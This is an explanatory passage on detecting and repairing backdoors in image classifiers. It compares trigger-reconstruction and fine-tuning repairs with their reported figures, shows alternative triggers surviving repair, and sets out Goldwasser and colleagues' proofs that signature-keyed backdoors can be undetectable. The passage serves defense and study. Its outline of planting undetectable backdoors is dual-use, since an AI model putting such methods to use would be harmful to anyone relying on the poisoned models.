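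Distillation uses a second network as a teacher. In neural attention distillation, the user fine-tunes the backdoored model so that its layers respond to the same parts of a picture as a clean teacher's layers. Selective amnesia needs neither a teacher nor a reconstructed trigger. The user trains the model on clean pictures with random labels until it can no longer do the ordinary task and the backdoor no longer works, then retrains it on the ordinary task with a small set of correct labels.

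TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of attack success it removed by the share of clean accuracy it kept. A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90% scores 0.90 × 0.947, or 0.85. In the image round, simple pruning scored 0.52. A network that corrects the model's internal outputs scored 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures), but its developers had trained it on 288 similar models, half of them backdoored, and most users would not have such a collection.

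### Reconstructing the trigger's effect inside the model

In November 2025, Iwahana and colleagues proposed moving the search from pixels to the layer just before the class scores. A trigger adds a roughly constant change, t, to that layer's outputs. The defender can't measure t without the trigger, so the method estimates it from clean pictures.

For each class k, the method finds the shortest shift s that would send every clean picture to that class. If hᵢ is the layer's output for picture i, and wₖ and wⱼ are the last layer's weights for classes k and j, the problem is to minimise

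½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)·(hᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every picture i and every other class j.

The condition requires class k's score to at least equal every rival's score after the shift (the formula leaves out the last layer's constants). For each rival, only the picture where it leads class k by the most matters. If "stop" leads "speed limit" by 4 points on one sign and 6 on another, a shift that gains "speed limit" 6 points is enough for both. This makes the search much simpler than Neural Cleanse's, because a standard solver can find the best answer directly.

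The method then looks for a class with an unusually short shift, much as Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small patch. It makes no assumptions about the trigger's appearance, so it can also cover warps and image-specific triggers. In the main tests, it picked the right class for all six attacks on all three datasets. But the researchers chose the threshold separately for each dataset. Their CIFAR-10 threshold would have flagged a clean model trained on Tiny ImageNet, so a user without clean models for comparison might choose a bad threshold.

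To repair the model, the defender fine-tunes it to give the correct label both for a clean picture and for the same picture with s added inside the network. Iwahana and colleagues compared this with eight other repairs, giving each one clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The attackers had poisoned 10% of the training set. The table shows averages over the six attacks on a ResNet-18 network for five of the repairs.

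| Repair | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | GTSRB clean accuracy | GTSRB attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 99.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.5% | 19.6% | 94.8% | 65.4% |
| ANP (prunes units sensitive to disturbance) | 89.9% | 49.3% | 84.2% | 59.4% |
| FT-SAM (a modified form of fine-tuning) | 92.9% | 2.0% | 94.6% | 34.1% |
| SAU (fine-tuning on adversarial examples) | 90.0% | 1.1% | 92.9% | 0.1% |
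| Iwahana and colleagues | 92.2% | 2.4% | 93.9% | 2.4% |

The new method's advantage is that it did well on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but the figures don't quite support the paper's abstract, which describes it as consistently superior. FT-SAM did slightly better on both measures on CIFAR-10, and SAU removed more of the attacks on GTSRB, with a loss of about one point of accuracy. The new method reduced accuracy more on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell from 62.0% to 56.3% in the test with a patch trigger.

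The averages also obscure cases where a defense failed completely. Fine-Pruning reduced the success rate of a warping trigger on CIFAR-10 to 0.8%, but a patch trigger still worked 100% of the time. FT-SAM nearly eliminated the patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, but the same attack still succeeded every time on GTSRB. A user who doesn't know how the attacker planted the backdoor can't tell from an average which result to expect. Iwahana and colleagues' own method assumes a single target class, and they leave models with several target classes to future work.

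### What remains after the known trigger stops working

Researchers usually judge a repair by whether the original trigger still works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, published in March 2026, tested whether other changes to a picture could still produce the target output after repair. It looked for small perturbations that moved the model's internal representation in the same direction as the original trigger did.

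Many alternative triggers still worked after the models were repaired. After neural attention distillation, the original triggers succeeded only 7% to 10% of the time, about what chance would give with ten classes, while the new perturbations succeeded 63% to 85% of the time. After BAN, a repair that works on the model's internal representation, the original triggers succeeded 8% to 21% of the time on CIFAR-10 and the new perturbations 74% to 87%. The paper's introduction gives a success rate above 90% for alternative triggers after repair, which is higher than either of these results. Teaching the model to ignore one set of perturbations usually didn't help, because a new search found others.

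The researchers conclude that the repairs broke the link with one trigger but left the backdoor in place. Their evidence that the backdoor remained is weaker. Targeted adversarial perturbations can fool models that never had a backdoor, and the main results don't include the same search on such models, so some of the 63% to 87% may be ordinary weakness. The perturbations were also specific to each picture, and calculating them required the model's weights, so the results don't show that somebody could activate the backdoor in a repaired model with a new sticker.

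The experiments still show that a low attack success rate for the original trigger does not prove that a repair worked. Wang and colleagues had found that a defender who has only a reconstructed trigger to test can also overestimate a repair. After they pruned 30% of the units in one layer of a face-recognition model, their reconstructed trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's real trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time.

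A better test would run the same search on the repaired model and on a comparable model that never had a backdoor. If the repaired model gave the target output much more readily, some of the backdoor probably remained. Iwahana and colleagues' repair acts on the internal direction, as *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* recommends, but in their main comparison they measure success only with the original triggers.

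### Backdoors that no practical test can find

All these scanners rely on some trace that known attacks leave. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can, in some settings, plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of computation would detect.

The most general theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Under that assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier, and someone who can only query the original and backdoored models can't feasibly find even one input on which the two differ. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, which the attacker can add by altering the input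 slightly. The theorem doesn't cover someone who can read the network's weights and structure, and who might notice the part that checks signatures.

Another of their theorems covers that case, but only for a narrower type of model, which transforms its inputs with randomly chosen waves. Only a single layer is trained on the results. The attacker secretly picks the waves from a distribution that looks random. If a certain problem related to lattices is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. The paper proves a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption. Neither proof covers the deep networks that TrojAI tested, but together the theorems rule out a scanner that works on every model.

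An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a user can sometimes correct a model's answers without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Suppose a model should double its input, and does so except at 3, where a backdoor makes it answer 100. To find the right answer for 3, the user picks a random number such as 10, queries the model on 13 and 10, and subtracts the second answer from the first, which gives 26 − 20 = 6. The attacker can't predict which inputs the user will query, so a backdoor that affects few inputs rarely changes the result. Repeating the process with other random numbers guards against the cases where it does.

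The method works only because the true rule has a known structure that links the answer at one input to the answers at others. The proofs cover rules that are close to linear or polynomial, and one other class of functions. Nobody has shown that the rule linking photographs to their labels has such a structure, so the result doesn't yet give users a way to repair an image classifier.
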